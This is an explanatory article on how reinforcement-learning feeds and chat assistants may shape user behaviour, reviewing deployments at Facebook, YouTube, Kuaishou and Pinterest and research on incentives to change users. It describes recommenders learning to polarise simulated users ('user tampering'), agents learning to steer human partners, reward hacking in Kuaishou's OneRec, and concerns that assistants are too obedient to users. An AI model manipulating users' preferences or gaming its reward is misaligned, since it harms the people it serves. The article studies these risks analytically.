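# Societal harms from reinforcement-learning systems that shape user behaviour

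## Where reinforcement learning is used in feeds and chat assistants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers choose, such as points in a video game or energy saved in a data centre. Companies also use the method in software that picks the next video in a feed, sends or withholds notifications, or writes a chatbot's replies. In these products the reward usually comes from what people do, such as clicking, watching for longer, returning the next morning or giving a thumbs-up. A program can earn more of this reward by serving people better but also, at least in principle, by changing what they want or how they behave. Worries about the societal harm of such systems start with this second possibility.

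Those worries combine three questions that need separate answers: whether a system has an incentive to change its users, whether it does change them, and whether the change is harmful. All three depend on which products use reinforcement learning and what they reward. The companies' own papers establish much of this, though unevenly.

### A video feed as a learning problem

In an app that shows one video at a time, the recommender system (the software that chooses which items a user sees) has some record of the person before each video, such as recent videos, likes and the time of day. That record is the *state*, and showing a particular video is the *action*. The person watches the video or swipes it away, and the system logs a *reward*, such as the number of seconds watched. Adding the video to the record creates a new state, and the process repeats. The *policy* is the rule that turns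 a state into the next action. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim of training as a policy that collects the most total reward over time. "Deep" means that a neural network represents the policy, since no table could list every possible viewing history.

The *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, determines how much later reward, such as a minute watched next week, counts toward total reward over time. Training maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward from the next video and r₂ the reward from the one after. Suppose a person would watch video A for 60 seconds and then close the app, but would watch video B for 40 seconds and then another video for 40. With γ = 0, only the next video counts, so A scores 60 and B scores 40. With γ = 0.9, A still scores 60, but B scores 40 + 0.9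 × 40 = 76. A system that counts only the immediate reward is called *myopic*, and one that also counts later reward is called *long-horizon*. The total is the same whether B was a better video or left the person restless enough to keep scrolling.

### Ranking, bandits and long horizons

A feed can work without reinforcement learning. In *supervised ranking*, engineers train a model on past logs to predict how a person will respond to an item, such as by clicking it, liking it or watching it to the end. A formula adds up the predictions with fixed weights, and the items with the highest scores go to the top. Training adjusts the model to make its predictions more accurate, rather than to increase clicks.

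A *bandit* learns by trying items, recording the reward from each and shifting towards those with higher rewards. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that a contextual bandit treats each situation as independent of anything the system did before. This assumption makes it myopic, because it can learn whether a video pleases or bores someone but doesn't account for how the video might change that person before the next one.

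In long-horizon reinforcement learning, the next state depends on the last action, so an action can receive credit for reward that arrives much later. Many such systems estimate Q(s, a), the discounted reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. They tend to choose the actions with the highest Q.

The three designs look much the same to users, since each shows videos they will probably watch. The labels don't reliably distinguish the designs either. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has run a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a horizon of one step, and Pinterest has brought the next week's return visits into a supervised ranker through its choice of what to predict.

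### Training a chat assistant

A chat assistant starts as a language model that learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Liu, 2023) describes the next step, in which people judge the model's answers, often by ranking alternatives. Engineers use those rankings to train a second network, called a *reward model*, that gives each answer a score r. The scores are commonly set so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B rises with r(A) − r(B). Engineers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. In the terms used for the video feed, the conversation so far is the state, the reply is the action, and the predicted approval is the reward.

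In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to a single prompt, and a reward model scores each one. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning a core component of how developers now finish training language models, and they apply the same algorithm to recommendation.

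Liu reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, gave truthful and informative answers more often than its predecessor, GPT-3. But a ranking gives little information about why one answer was better, raters disagree, and InstructGPT's makers thought it might be too obedient to its users. A company can also replace or supplement hired raters with signals from users, such as a thumbs-up, a longer conversation or a return the next day. Meta's character chatbots and OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, both discussed under chat assistants, are examples. The standard method has a short horizon because the score covers only the reply, not what the person does the following week. User signals can lengthen the horizon if the reward model learns to predict later behaviour.

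### Facebook's notifications and YouTube's homepage, 2018–2019

The clearest early account of a long-horizon system in a consumer product is *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), which describes Facebook's platform for training such systems and its use on push notifications. Facebook had previously filtered notifications using a supervised ranking score, a weighted sum of predicted clicks and predicted "meaningful interactions". That score did not account for a notification's long-term effects or for what would have happened if it had not been sent.

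In the new version, the state describes the person and the candidate notification, and the system chooses whether to send or drop it. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook and subtracts a penalty for each notification sent. The system estimates the value of each action, Q(send) and Q(drop), and sends the notification only if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by more than a threshold. The difference is small for someone who would have opened the app anyway, so the system drops the notification. A controller adjusts the threshold to keep the proportion of notifications sent close to the old system's, which suggests that the improvement did not come from sending more. The model retrained daily on the behaviour of people exposed to it.

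Facebook tested the change with an *A/B test*, a randomised comparison of two product versions on real users. Gauci and colleagues report "a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions", but give neither a figure for the improvement nor the discount factor for notifications. A related system, which notifies the administrators of Facebook pages, was trained on several weeks of data, and daily, weekly and monthly activity all rose without loss of notification quality. When Facebook announced the platform's public release, it also listed suggestions from its assistant M and the quality of streaming video among the platform's uses. Some uses, such as adjusting video quality, do not concern what people want.

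*Horizon* includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning before anyone trains on it. Among other things, the tool looks for a feature of the state that the system's actions affect and that also predicts reward. If no feature predicts reward, Gauci and colleagues point out, a bandit algorithm would be enough. For notifications, part of the state is a description of a person. The check therefore identifies the cases where the system can act on its surroundings, including users, in ways that increase later reward. It does not distinguish an innocuous feature, such as how recently the person logged in, from something closer to a habit.

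*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of two systems that YouTube published in the same period. The system put a policy with millions of possible actions into production. It uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The system learns from logs produced by older policies, which over-represent whatever those policies showed most. To correct for this, it weights each logged choice by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a small simulation in which ten items carry rewards from 1 to 10 and the old policy shows the worst items most often. The learner finds the best item with the correction but settles on middling ones without it.

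*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that YouTube judged the live system by viewing time. The policy controlled only part of the recommender. Each improved version served as the control for the next, so the separate gains do not add up to one figure. Matveev and colleagues note that the earlier work corrected each choice with a single ratio and ignored the ratios for later steps, which biases the estimate of later reward.

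SlateQ, the other YouTube system, gives the better evidence on the effect of a longer horizon, because its test changed little else. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes the test. The existing homepage ranker scored videos by expected immediate engagement. SlateQ replaced that term with an estimate of cumulative engagement over a capped number of days, and kept the same network structure and input features. To keep the problem manageable, it calculates the value of a whole page of suggestions from the values of its items, each weighted by the chance that the user picks it. It discounts later engagement by elapsed time rather than by number of visits, since homepage visits can be hours or weeks apart.

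Over three weeks, the small share of users who received the long-horizon version had more engagement time per session than the control group. The difference was consistent and statistically significant, but the paper shows its size only in a chart. In simulation, the long-horizon recommender also chose items of higher average quality than the myopic one, so accounting for future engagement can discourage clickbait as well as encourage hooks. The papers on *Horizon*, the REINFORCE policy and SlateQ are seven or eight years old. They establish that Facebook and YouTube ran long-horizon learning on live users, but they don't show what the two companies run in 2026.

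### Kuaishou and the time until return

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou that is trained to minimise the time between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. Unlike watch time, this interval measures what happens while the person is away from the app.

The policy chooses eight weights for combining the predictions of eight existing models, which estimate watch time, likes, follows, comments and so on for each candidate video. The app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. When the person comes back, the system measures how long they stayed away. Because that signal arrives hours or days late and depends on much besides the videos, training also uses an immediate reward equal to the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments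 and shares. The discount factor is 0.95 per session, with no discounting inside a session, so a return ten sessions from now counts about 60% as much as the next one.

In the A/B test, the comparison group used a standard search method to tune the same kind of weights. After about a hundred days, the learned policy had raised the frequency of app opens by 0.45%, the number of daily users by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. At the 400 million daily users that Kuaishou reported two years later, 0.2% is about 800,000 people a day. Cai and colleagues write that the company had fully launched the system. Tests in a simulator built on public Kuaishou data isolated the effect of the time horizon. A basic version that counted only the next return brought users back after 2.00 days on average, and one that also counted later returns (γ = 0.9) brought them back after 1.96 days.

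Retention is the closest of the rewards in these papers to a direct measure of how strongly an app draws people back. Cai and colleagues take it to reflect satisfaction. That may be right for most users, but the experiment does not test it, because nobody asked users whether they were satisfied.

### The generative recommenders of 2025 and 2026

Kuaishou has since begun to replace the multi-stage recommender that used such a policy with a single model, OneRec. In a conventional recommender, fast models narrow billions of items to a few hundred, and slower models rank those that remain. OneRec represents every video as a code of three tokens and generates the code of the next video much as a language model generates the next word. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025), it handles about a quarter of the requests in Kuaishou's main app and its lighter version.

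OneRec's reward, like a chat assistant's, comes from a reward model. The model is trained on clicks, long views, likes and other behaviour, which it combines into one personal "preference score". For a 1% sample of users in the training stream, OneRec generates 512 candidate videos, the reward model scores them, and a variant of the group-relative algorithm raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones. In a one-week A/B test on 5% of traffic, OneRec alone roughly matched the old pipeline. When the reward model also made the final selection among the candidates, time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the lighter one. The part of these increases due to reinforcement learning with the preference score was 0.26% and 0.22%, respectively.

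The same report also describes side effects. With predicted viewing as the only reward, one configuration raised watch time by 5.2% over the old system while the number of videos viewed fell by 15%, although most of that fall predated the reinforcement learning. Letting the model learn from its own latest output raised the predicted viewing rate by 5.6% but actual time in the app by only 0.04%. The team attributes this gap to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model raised its score without much improving what the score was supposed to measure. OneRec also showed more videos from content farms until the team reduced the reward for them, which cut their exposure by 9.59% and left watch time stable. This suggests that a company can reduce at least some side effects by changing the reward.

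The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training a successor model on the reward model's scores with training it on real user feedback. Using the scores did more to increase likes and other interactions, while real feedback did more to increase time in the app, which Kuaishou treats as the most important metric. In two test settings, the second version increased time in the app by 0.467% and 0.741% compared with the first.

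The newest recommenders in the published record use more reinforcement learning than YouTube's did in 2019 but, as far as one can tell, optimise over a shorter horizon. Matveev and colleagues, who work at the Russian company VK, argue that deployments like OneRec align the generator with the reward model, which is in effect a ranker, and do not optimise long-term reward. OneRec's published objective supports this, since it scores each generated video separately and has no term for what the user does afterwards. In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues, several of them from Kuaishou, study the same arrangement, with a fixed "teacher" model supplying the reward for the next item, but they test it only on public benchmarks. VK's own proposal uses a longer horizon, training a music recommender on whole listening sessions with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, but its gains are estimates from logged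 data, with no live test.

### Pinterest, the boundary case

Pinterest, by contrast, has pursued long-term engagement without reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of two consecutive weeks. About 4% of these users were then active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks, and the study looked for behaviour that preceded this increase. Saving images and following long trails from one image to the next, which the paper calls "rabbit holes", predicted the increase. Skimming many topics did not predict it once the analysis controlled for how much each person had seen.

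Engineers then turned these signs into labels, and the ranking models learned to predict them along with clicks and saves. A video or image now scores higher if it is likely to start a long trail, and lower if people tend to open it and leave within a second. The final score is a weighted sum of predictions, the same form as Facebook's old notification filter. Wang and colleagues say they wanted to avoid REINFORCE-type policy-gradient training, which they find hard to run across many parts of a product. In A/B tests on the home feed, the reward for deeper sessions raised sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%, time in the app by 0.10% and weekly users by about 0.1%. Search, related images and notifications now use similar rewards.

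Strictly defined, this is supervised ranking, and the model does not plan ahead. But the system as a whole, including the people who work on it, optimises for return visits. Analysts choose labels that predict return, an automatic search generates candidate weights, and A/B tests determine which changes are kept. A rule that covered only "reinforcement learning" would not apply to this system. This slow process can also miss effects on some users. The first penalty for quick exits improved the home feed's overall numbers, and only longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often.

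### How the concern entered the literature

Whittlestone and colleagues surveyed the societal effects of deep reinforcement learning in 2021. Facebook's notifications were among the few practical uses they could name, and they wrote mainly about what wider use would lead to. Three of their concerns involve persuasion, while others involve robots, power grids and jobs.

One risk is that companies collect, or infer, more sensitive facts about people than a fixed product would need. A system that keeps learning needs a steady stream of observations, and it chooses actions better when it has a more detailed model of each user. OneRec, whose input can draw on up to 100,000 past videos per user, is broadly consistent with this prediction, though supervised rankers also need a lot of data. Another risk is deliberate misuse, since someone could train a system to find the message that most persuades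 each individual, whether to sell products or spread propaganda. One modest proposal is for regulators to find ways to require openness about where recommender systems use reinforcement learning.

The concern that has since drawn the most argument is that the choice of reward can cause harm even when no one intends it. Whittlestone and colleagues separate two ways this can happen. The reward may fail to capture what the designer meant, as when a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit targets for points without ever finishing the race. Or it may capture the designer's aim perfectly and still harm others, because a company's interest in engagement differs from its users' interest in spending their time well. Their main example of the second is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that algorithms trained to maximise clicks had changed users' preferences to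 make them more predictable, moved people towards more extreme content, and thereby fed political conflict. This account combines separate claims about an incentive, an effect and a harm. Whittlestone and colleagues repeat it without measurements of their own, and the algorithms it describes may not have used reinforcement learning.

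## Why a system rewarded for engagement can gain by changing its users

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks can collect more of them by making people easier to predict than by just learning what each person likes and showing more of it. He connected this to extreme content because, on his account, people with extreme political views click more predictably. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states as a general rule that algorithms pursuing clicks over the long term "will" learn to manipulate people in this way. In a later statement to the US Senate, Russell listed such manipulation among the risks of AI systems already in use.

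The word "predictable" needs some care here. A person who never clicks is perfectly predictable and worth nothing to a system rewarded for clicks. Such a system gains when clicks become more likely, and predictability helps only because it makes the right post easier to find. Read this way, the argument rests on five premises:

1. Recommendations change what people will click on later.
2. Some of these changes raise later reward.
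3. Training gives earlier recommendations credit for later reward.
4. The system has enough data to find the recommendations that produce such changes.
5. Nothing in the objective counts against them.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three claims about an incentive. The incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise reward, *revealed* if a particular training method would learn that behaviour given enough data and capacity, and *pursued* if the trained system behaves that way. A feed can therefore have an incentive to change its users without learning to act on it.

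### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a feed has 30 posts to show a person and earns one point per click. The person has a 0.4 probability of clicking a post they agree with and a 0.1 probability of clicking one from the opposing side. Each opposing post also irritates them into firmer loyalty to their own side, which multiplies their probability of clicking posts they agree with by 1.1, up to a maximum of 0.75.

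Showing only agreeable posts yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. Seven opposing posts at the start yield only 0.7 expected clicks, but they raise the probability of a click on each agreeable post to the ceiling of 0.75, since 0.4 × 1.1⁷ is about 0.78. The other 23 posts, all agreeable, then yield 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 expected clicks. The total is 17.95, about 50% more than with agreeable posts alone.

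| Opposing posts shown first | Expected clicks over 8 posts | Expected clicks over 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 3.18 | 12.86 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 15.63 |
| 7 | 1.45 | 17.95 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 17.30 |

The first opposing post loses 0.3 clicks immediately and adds 0.04 to the expected clicks from every agreeable post after it. Making up the loss takes eight later posts, so showing the opposing post lowers total expected clicks in a feed of eight posts or fewer. The plan with seven opposing posts trails until the thirteenth post, when both plans reach 5.2 clicks. In an endless feed, the system gains from showing the first opposing post only if its discount factor γ is above roughly 0.88, so a myopic system, with γ = 0, never shows it.

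This arithmetic doesn't depend on the posts being political. The same plan would earn the same reward if the "opposing posts" were chess lessons that a beginner mostly skips at first and then comes to enjoy, so an incentive to change someone is not by itself a reason to expect harm.

### Changed behaviour and changed wants

There is little doubt that recommendations change behaviour. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) collects experiments showing this. At the furniture retailer Wayfair, for instance, recommendations led people to search more and made them more likely to buy. A stronger objection is that people's behaviour can change without any change in what they want. A feed may only have shown them something they would always have liked.

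A recent field experiment shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a "sleep reminder" campaign on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the platform boosted short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. That group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and its overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

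Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting rise in use to a change in the recommendations, not in users' preferences. On their account, the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content, so they had few chances to show that they liked it. During the campaign they saw more of it and responded, and the system recorded those responses and kept supplying related videos after the campaign ended. The randomised comparison establishes the rise in use, but the explanation rests on patterns in the logs, such as which kinds of video people saw afterwards and how the effect varied with their earlier exposure. A lasting change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that preferences have changed.

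People may also resist this influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person whose opinion starts at x₀, on a scale from −1 to 1, and whose feed keeps recommending posts at position u₀. Someone who always clicks ends up at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, a weighted average of the two positions. With η = 0.25, a firm opponent at −1 whose feed recommends posts at +1 ends up at +0.5. Someone who gradually uses the feed less drifts back to x₀. A companion model, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), adds a social network and people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their own views. Because both results are mathematical, they show that drift depends on how people respond, but not how common each response is.

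A user need not change deeply for the system to have this incentive. The user might learn that a channel exists, form a habit of opening the app at midnight or adopt a new political outlook. Each of these changes persists and affects later clicks, so any of them is enough to make the first premise true. Whether anyone has been harmed depends greatly on which change occurred.

A recommender can also change users' behaviour without any incentive to do so. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulated recommenders that learn from behaviour their own suggestions have already shaped. This feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike without a matching gain in how well the items suited them. Even recommenders that do not plan ahead can produce this result.

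### Whether changing people pays

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but argues that current ones probably don't. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, so the gain from doing so would be much smaller than both the noise and the gain from showing people what they already like.

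The part of this objection about noise is weaker than the part about existing tastes. Noise averages out over many users, and large companies can measure very small effects, as Kuaishou did with next-day retention. A system can match tastes and change them at the same time, as the 23 agreeable posts in the worked example do, but a system with limited data and capacity will tend to learn the large and easy gains first. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that one incentive can dominate another, so that a learner never pursues the smaller one.

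The reward a system gains from changing a user depends on how large the change is and how long it lasts. If each opposing post multiplied the click probability by 1.01 rather than 1.1, it would take about 75 later posts to make up for the expected clicks lost on the first. Russell's answer to doubts about size, given in an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), is that hundreds of nudges a day, for days on end, can move people's beliefs and preferences a long way. At that rate, a user would see 75 posts in less than a day. This answer holds only if the effect of each nudge lasts until the reward arrives, and Russell offered no measurement of that.

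The change that most increases the system's reward could be a good one, as YouTube's simulations of SlateQ suggest. The second premise is only that some changes to users increase the reward.

### Short-sighted training and the outer loop

Most feeds may not optimise far enough ahead for any of this to matter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains why platforms rank posts by predicted immediate engagement. Companies care about revenue and whether people come back, but they have no good way to connect the choice of one post with an effect months later. They target engagement because it gives them feedback on every post. Such a ranker is close to the case γ = 0, in which the detour is never the better choice.

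Facebook's notifications, YouTube's SlateQ and Kuaishou's retention system are exceptions that partly answer the objection. All three gave credit for reward that arrived hours or days later. A commenter on the Forum post cited the Facebook paper as grounds for more concern, but said a myopic bandit might have done just as well. SlateQ's live test against a myopic ranker partly addresses that doubt.

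Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. For a recommender, this can be a change in who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or a change in what a given reader clicks. The shift is not always bad, since a good collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing collisions. It is a problem when a system scores better by making its task easier in a way that nobody intended.

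A myopic learner should have no reason to change its users, because the benefit always arrives later. Krueger and colleagues tested that assumption with a small game in which the learner either cooperates or defects each round. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −½. A learner that counts only the current round should still defect every time, and learners trained in the ordinary way did so.

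They then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts or selects among the learners. Their main version, *population-based training*, runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. A learner that happens to have been cooperating benefits from its own earlier choice, so it scores well and gets copied. With large populations, this selection often led the learners to cooperate, even though no learner's own training took future rewards into account. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

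An outer loop that used a different algorithm, REINFORCE, also produced cooperation, but only when it added up rewards over more than one round, which suggests that the longer time scale is one cause. Cooperation also occurred without an outer loop. Q-learning alone, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with the discount factor γ set to 0. The learner mostly repeated its last action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the reward from earlier cooperation, and the learner credited that reward to the wrong action. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

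Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, rewarded for predicting which kind of article a reader would click. Showing an article raised the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, accuracy rose faster than without selection, readers' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed sooner. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak learners cannot discover how to gain from changing readers. Because the researchers had built the drift into the environment, the experiment is evidence that selection can enlarge a shift, but it does not test whether real readers shift in this way.

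Companies also run an outer loop when they compare versions of a product in A/B tests and keep the winners. Krueger and colleagues studied training algorithms, so extending their findings to product teams is an inference, but the worked example shows how it would work. Suppose a company compares two myopic feeds, and some quirk makes one of them open with seven opposing posts. In a test that lasts 12 posts, the quirky version loses. In a test that lasts 30, it wins by 17.95 clicks to 12, and the company ships it, even if nobody on the team knows why it won. The length of the test plays the role of the discount factor.

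This selection may be weaker than in the experiments because a product team compares a few versions over weeks, whereas population-based training can sort through a large population every few steps. Engineers also usually choose the differences between versions for other reasons, so a quirk like the one above has to arise by accident. But the process runs for years, and each winner can become the starting point for the next test, as it did with YouTube's REINFORCE system. Pinterest's supervised ranker acquired its longer horizon through a similar process.

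### Learning to influence people from recorded behaviour

A system also has to learn which recommendations change people. A company can't let an untrained policy experiment freely on its customers, so it does much of the training on logs of what older systems did. If none of those systems influenced anyone on purpose, the logs would seem to contain no examples of deliberate influence to copy.

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) tested this with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and doesn't try out actions during training. Here, the record came from games played by pairs of people. Most games followed the standard rules, but in a few, one player also earned a small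 reward, unknown to the partner, for moving ingredients onto counters. The researchers then rescored these games for a new goal, such as double points if the human partner delivers the soup, and trained an agent on them.

The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and walk off to fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped the onion they were carrying, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues confirmed that no recorded pair had done this, though the steps appeared separately. Some players had put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and others had picked up a nearby plate. The algorithm combined these steps because it could estimate that the first situation leads to the second and the second leads to points. With ten human partners, the agent scored higher than both the agents trained to imitate the recorded players and one trained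 by self-play in a simulator.

Another experiment tested whether an agent could change its partner's strategy. Soup made only from tomatoes earned double, but the partner didn't know this. The agent had to estimate its partner's goal from recent moves. It learned to block the way to the onions while the partner seemed to be heading there, and to return to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes. As a control, Hong and colleagues paired every agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents then did about equally well, so the advantage with human partners came from changing what those partners did. In this experiment, the recorded games did include attempts at influence, because one player in each pair had known about the bonus.

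The study answers the objection in principle by showing that a learner can find ways to influence people in data where nobody succeeds at it. It doesn't show that feeds do so. The game has six actions per player and gives a score within minutes, and a partner who starts fetching tomatoes has changed tactics rather than values. Hong and colleagues also wanted to help people play better, and they leave open whether the method extends to realistic settings such as dialogue.

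### What the objective leaves out

Companies do put more than engagement into their objectives. Facebook's includes a penalty on notifications, and Kuaishou's gives content farms a lower reward. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, calculating engagement may be only a small part of a platform's code. People can also leave a service that treats them badly, and a long-horizon system then loses all their future clicks.

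These penalties cover only what someone thought to measure. None of them depends on why a person clicks, so a click counts the same whether the feed changed the person's preferences or served the ones they already had. The possibility that users will leave discourages changes that drive them away, but the system still gains from changes that bring them back more often, including ones they would regret. A penalty for changing preferences would require estimating what the person would have wanted without the feed's influence, which is itself difficult.

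### Drawing the incentive

All five premises concern causes, and a diagram of causes can show where an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses a *causal influence diagram*, which has three kinds of node. A decision node represents what the system chooses, such as which posts to show, and a utility node represents what it is rewarded for, such as clicks. The remaining nodes represent everything else that matters, including the user's opinions. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the paper's recommendation example, posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions.

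The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable, such as the user's opinion, if influencing that variable is a means to reward. The incentive exists if, for every policy that earns the most reward possible, expected reward would change when the user's opinion is replaced with the one a different decision d would have produced and everything the system does stays the same. In symbols, the condition is E[U(O_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the reward and O_d is the opinion that d would have produced.

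The worked example meets this condition when the whole sequence of 30 posts counts as one decision. Seven opposing posts followed by 23 agreeable ones get 17.95 clicks. If the person's opinion were the same as it would be after only agreeable posts, this sequence would get 0.7 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9 clicks. That is fewer than the 12 clicks from showing agreeable posts throughout, so the sequence gets more clicks only because it changes the person's opinion.

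Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. The incentive can therefore be ruled out without calculating expected rewards. For example, there is no such incentive on the opinions a person held before opening the app, because no arrow reaches them from the decision, even though they would be useful to control. There is also none on a variable that has no effect on reward. If a feed makes people sleep badly, but their tiredness never affects their clicks, the feed harms them without any incentive to do so.

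A complete chain shows only that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers that fits the diagram. It does not show how strong the incentive would be, and the diagram itself has to be right. An incentive is also different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from controlling a variable. A complete chain is therefore not enough to support the claim that a feed "wants" to polarise people.

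### User tampering in simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, extend the diagram to a feed that makes one recommendation after another, mainly by adding a variable for the user's interests, which the system can't observe. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, click the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, whereas Bob clicks because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click the next article, on federal politics. What people read can also affect their interests, so a recommendation can affect a user's interests, which affect later behaviour and therefore the system's reward.

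The chain underlies the definitions of learnable and exploited user tampering. User tampering is *learnable* if the system could raise its expected reward by influencing the user's hidden interests. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its trained policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect later interests. A system may fail to learn a learnable strategy because it has too little data or by chance. Exploitation is also hard to demonstrate, because the definition compares the actual system with one trained in a world that doesn't exist.

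Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations from three sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing, and earns a point for each click. The simulated users were of five types, from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user began with click probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three sources. When a left-wing or right-wing user received a post from the opposite side, their probability of clicking their own side's posts rose on average, up to a limit of 0.75. The recommender's only inputs were the numbers of posts shown and clicked from each source. It used Q-learning with γ = 0.999, so the last click counted almost as much as the first. The researchers chose the simple form of Q-learning over a deep network because it provably converges on the best policy, and they wanted to know whether that policy involved tampering with users.

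They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. For the left-wing and right-wing users it settled into three phases:

- *Profiling.* For about the first quarter, it tested how the user responded to different sources. With left-wing users it mostly tried left-wing and centrist posts.
- *Polarising.* In the second quarter, it mainly showed posts from the opposing side, although these seldom earned a click.
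- *Satisfying.* In the second half, it mainly showed posts from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often.

The recommender simply showed centrist users posts that matched their initial tastes. These users act as a kind of control, because the recommender could not polarise them in the simulation. The same three phases appeared with four types of user absent from training, and retraining produced much the same policy each time. The recommender had evidently learned a general method for working out which way a user leaned and then pushing them further in that direction.

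Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users. They based it on field evidence that exposure to opposing views can harden people's own, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. The simulation assumes the first two premises of Russell's argument and supplies as much training data as the learner needs. Under these conditions, a capable long-horizon learner exploits the effect without anyone programming that strategy, but this is not evidence that the same opportunity exists on a real platform.

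The other limit is that a crude baseline run by Kasirzadeh and Evans earned similar reward. It recommended at random for the first third of each episode, then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this result as a further cause for concern, because training kept arriving at the harmful policy when a harmless one was nearly as good. It can equally suggest that tampering added little reward even in a world designed to reward it. Neither reading rests on a clean comparison, because some of the baseline's random posts come from the opposing side and polarise users by accident. With the worked example's figures, ten random recommendations would raise the click probability from 0.4 to about 0.55 on average. The baseline therefore earns some reward from changing its users, although it does not exploit the change in the sense of the definition.

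### Later simulations

Later work has simulated more elaborate users. Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, uses a simulation inspired by a model of political opinion in which content can pull people towards a view or push them away from it. Some of its recommenders had rewards designed to polarise or depolarise users. This danger differs from user tampering because the designer wants the change and builds it into the reward. Sparr presents the thesis as a warning about future methods, not as proof that such manipulation is happening or is possible with current technology.

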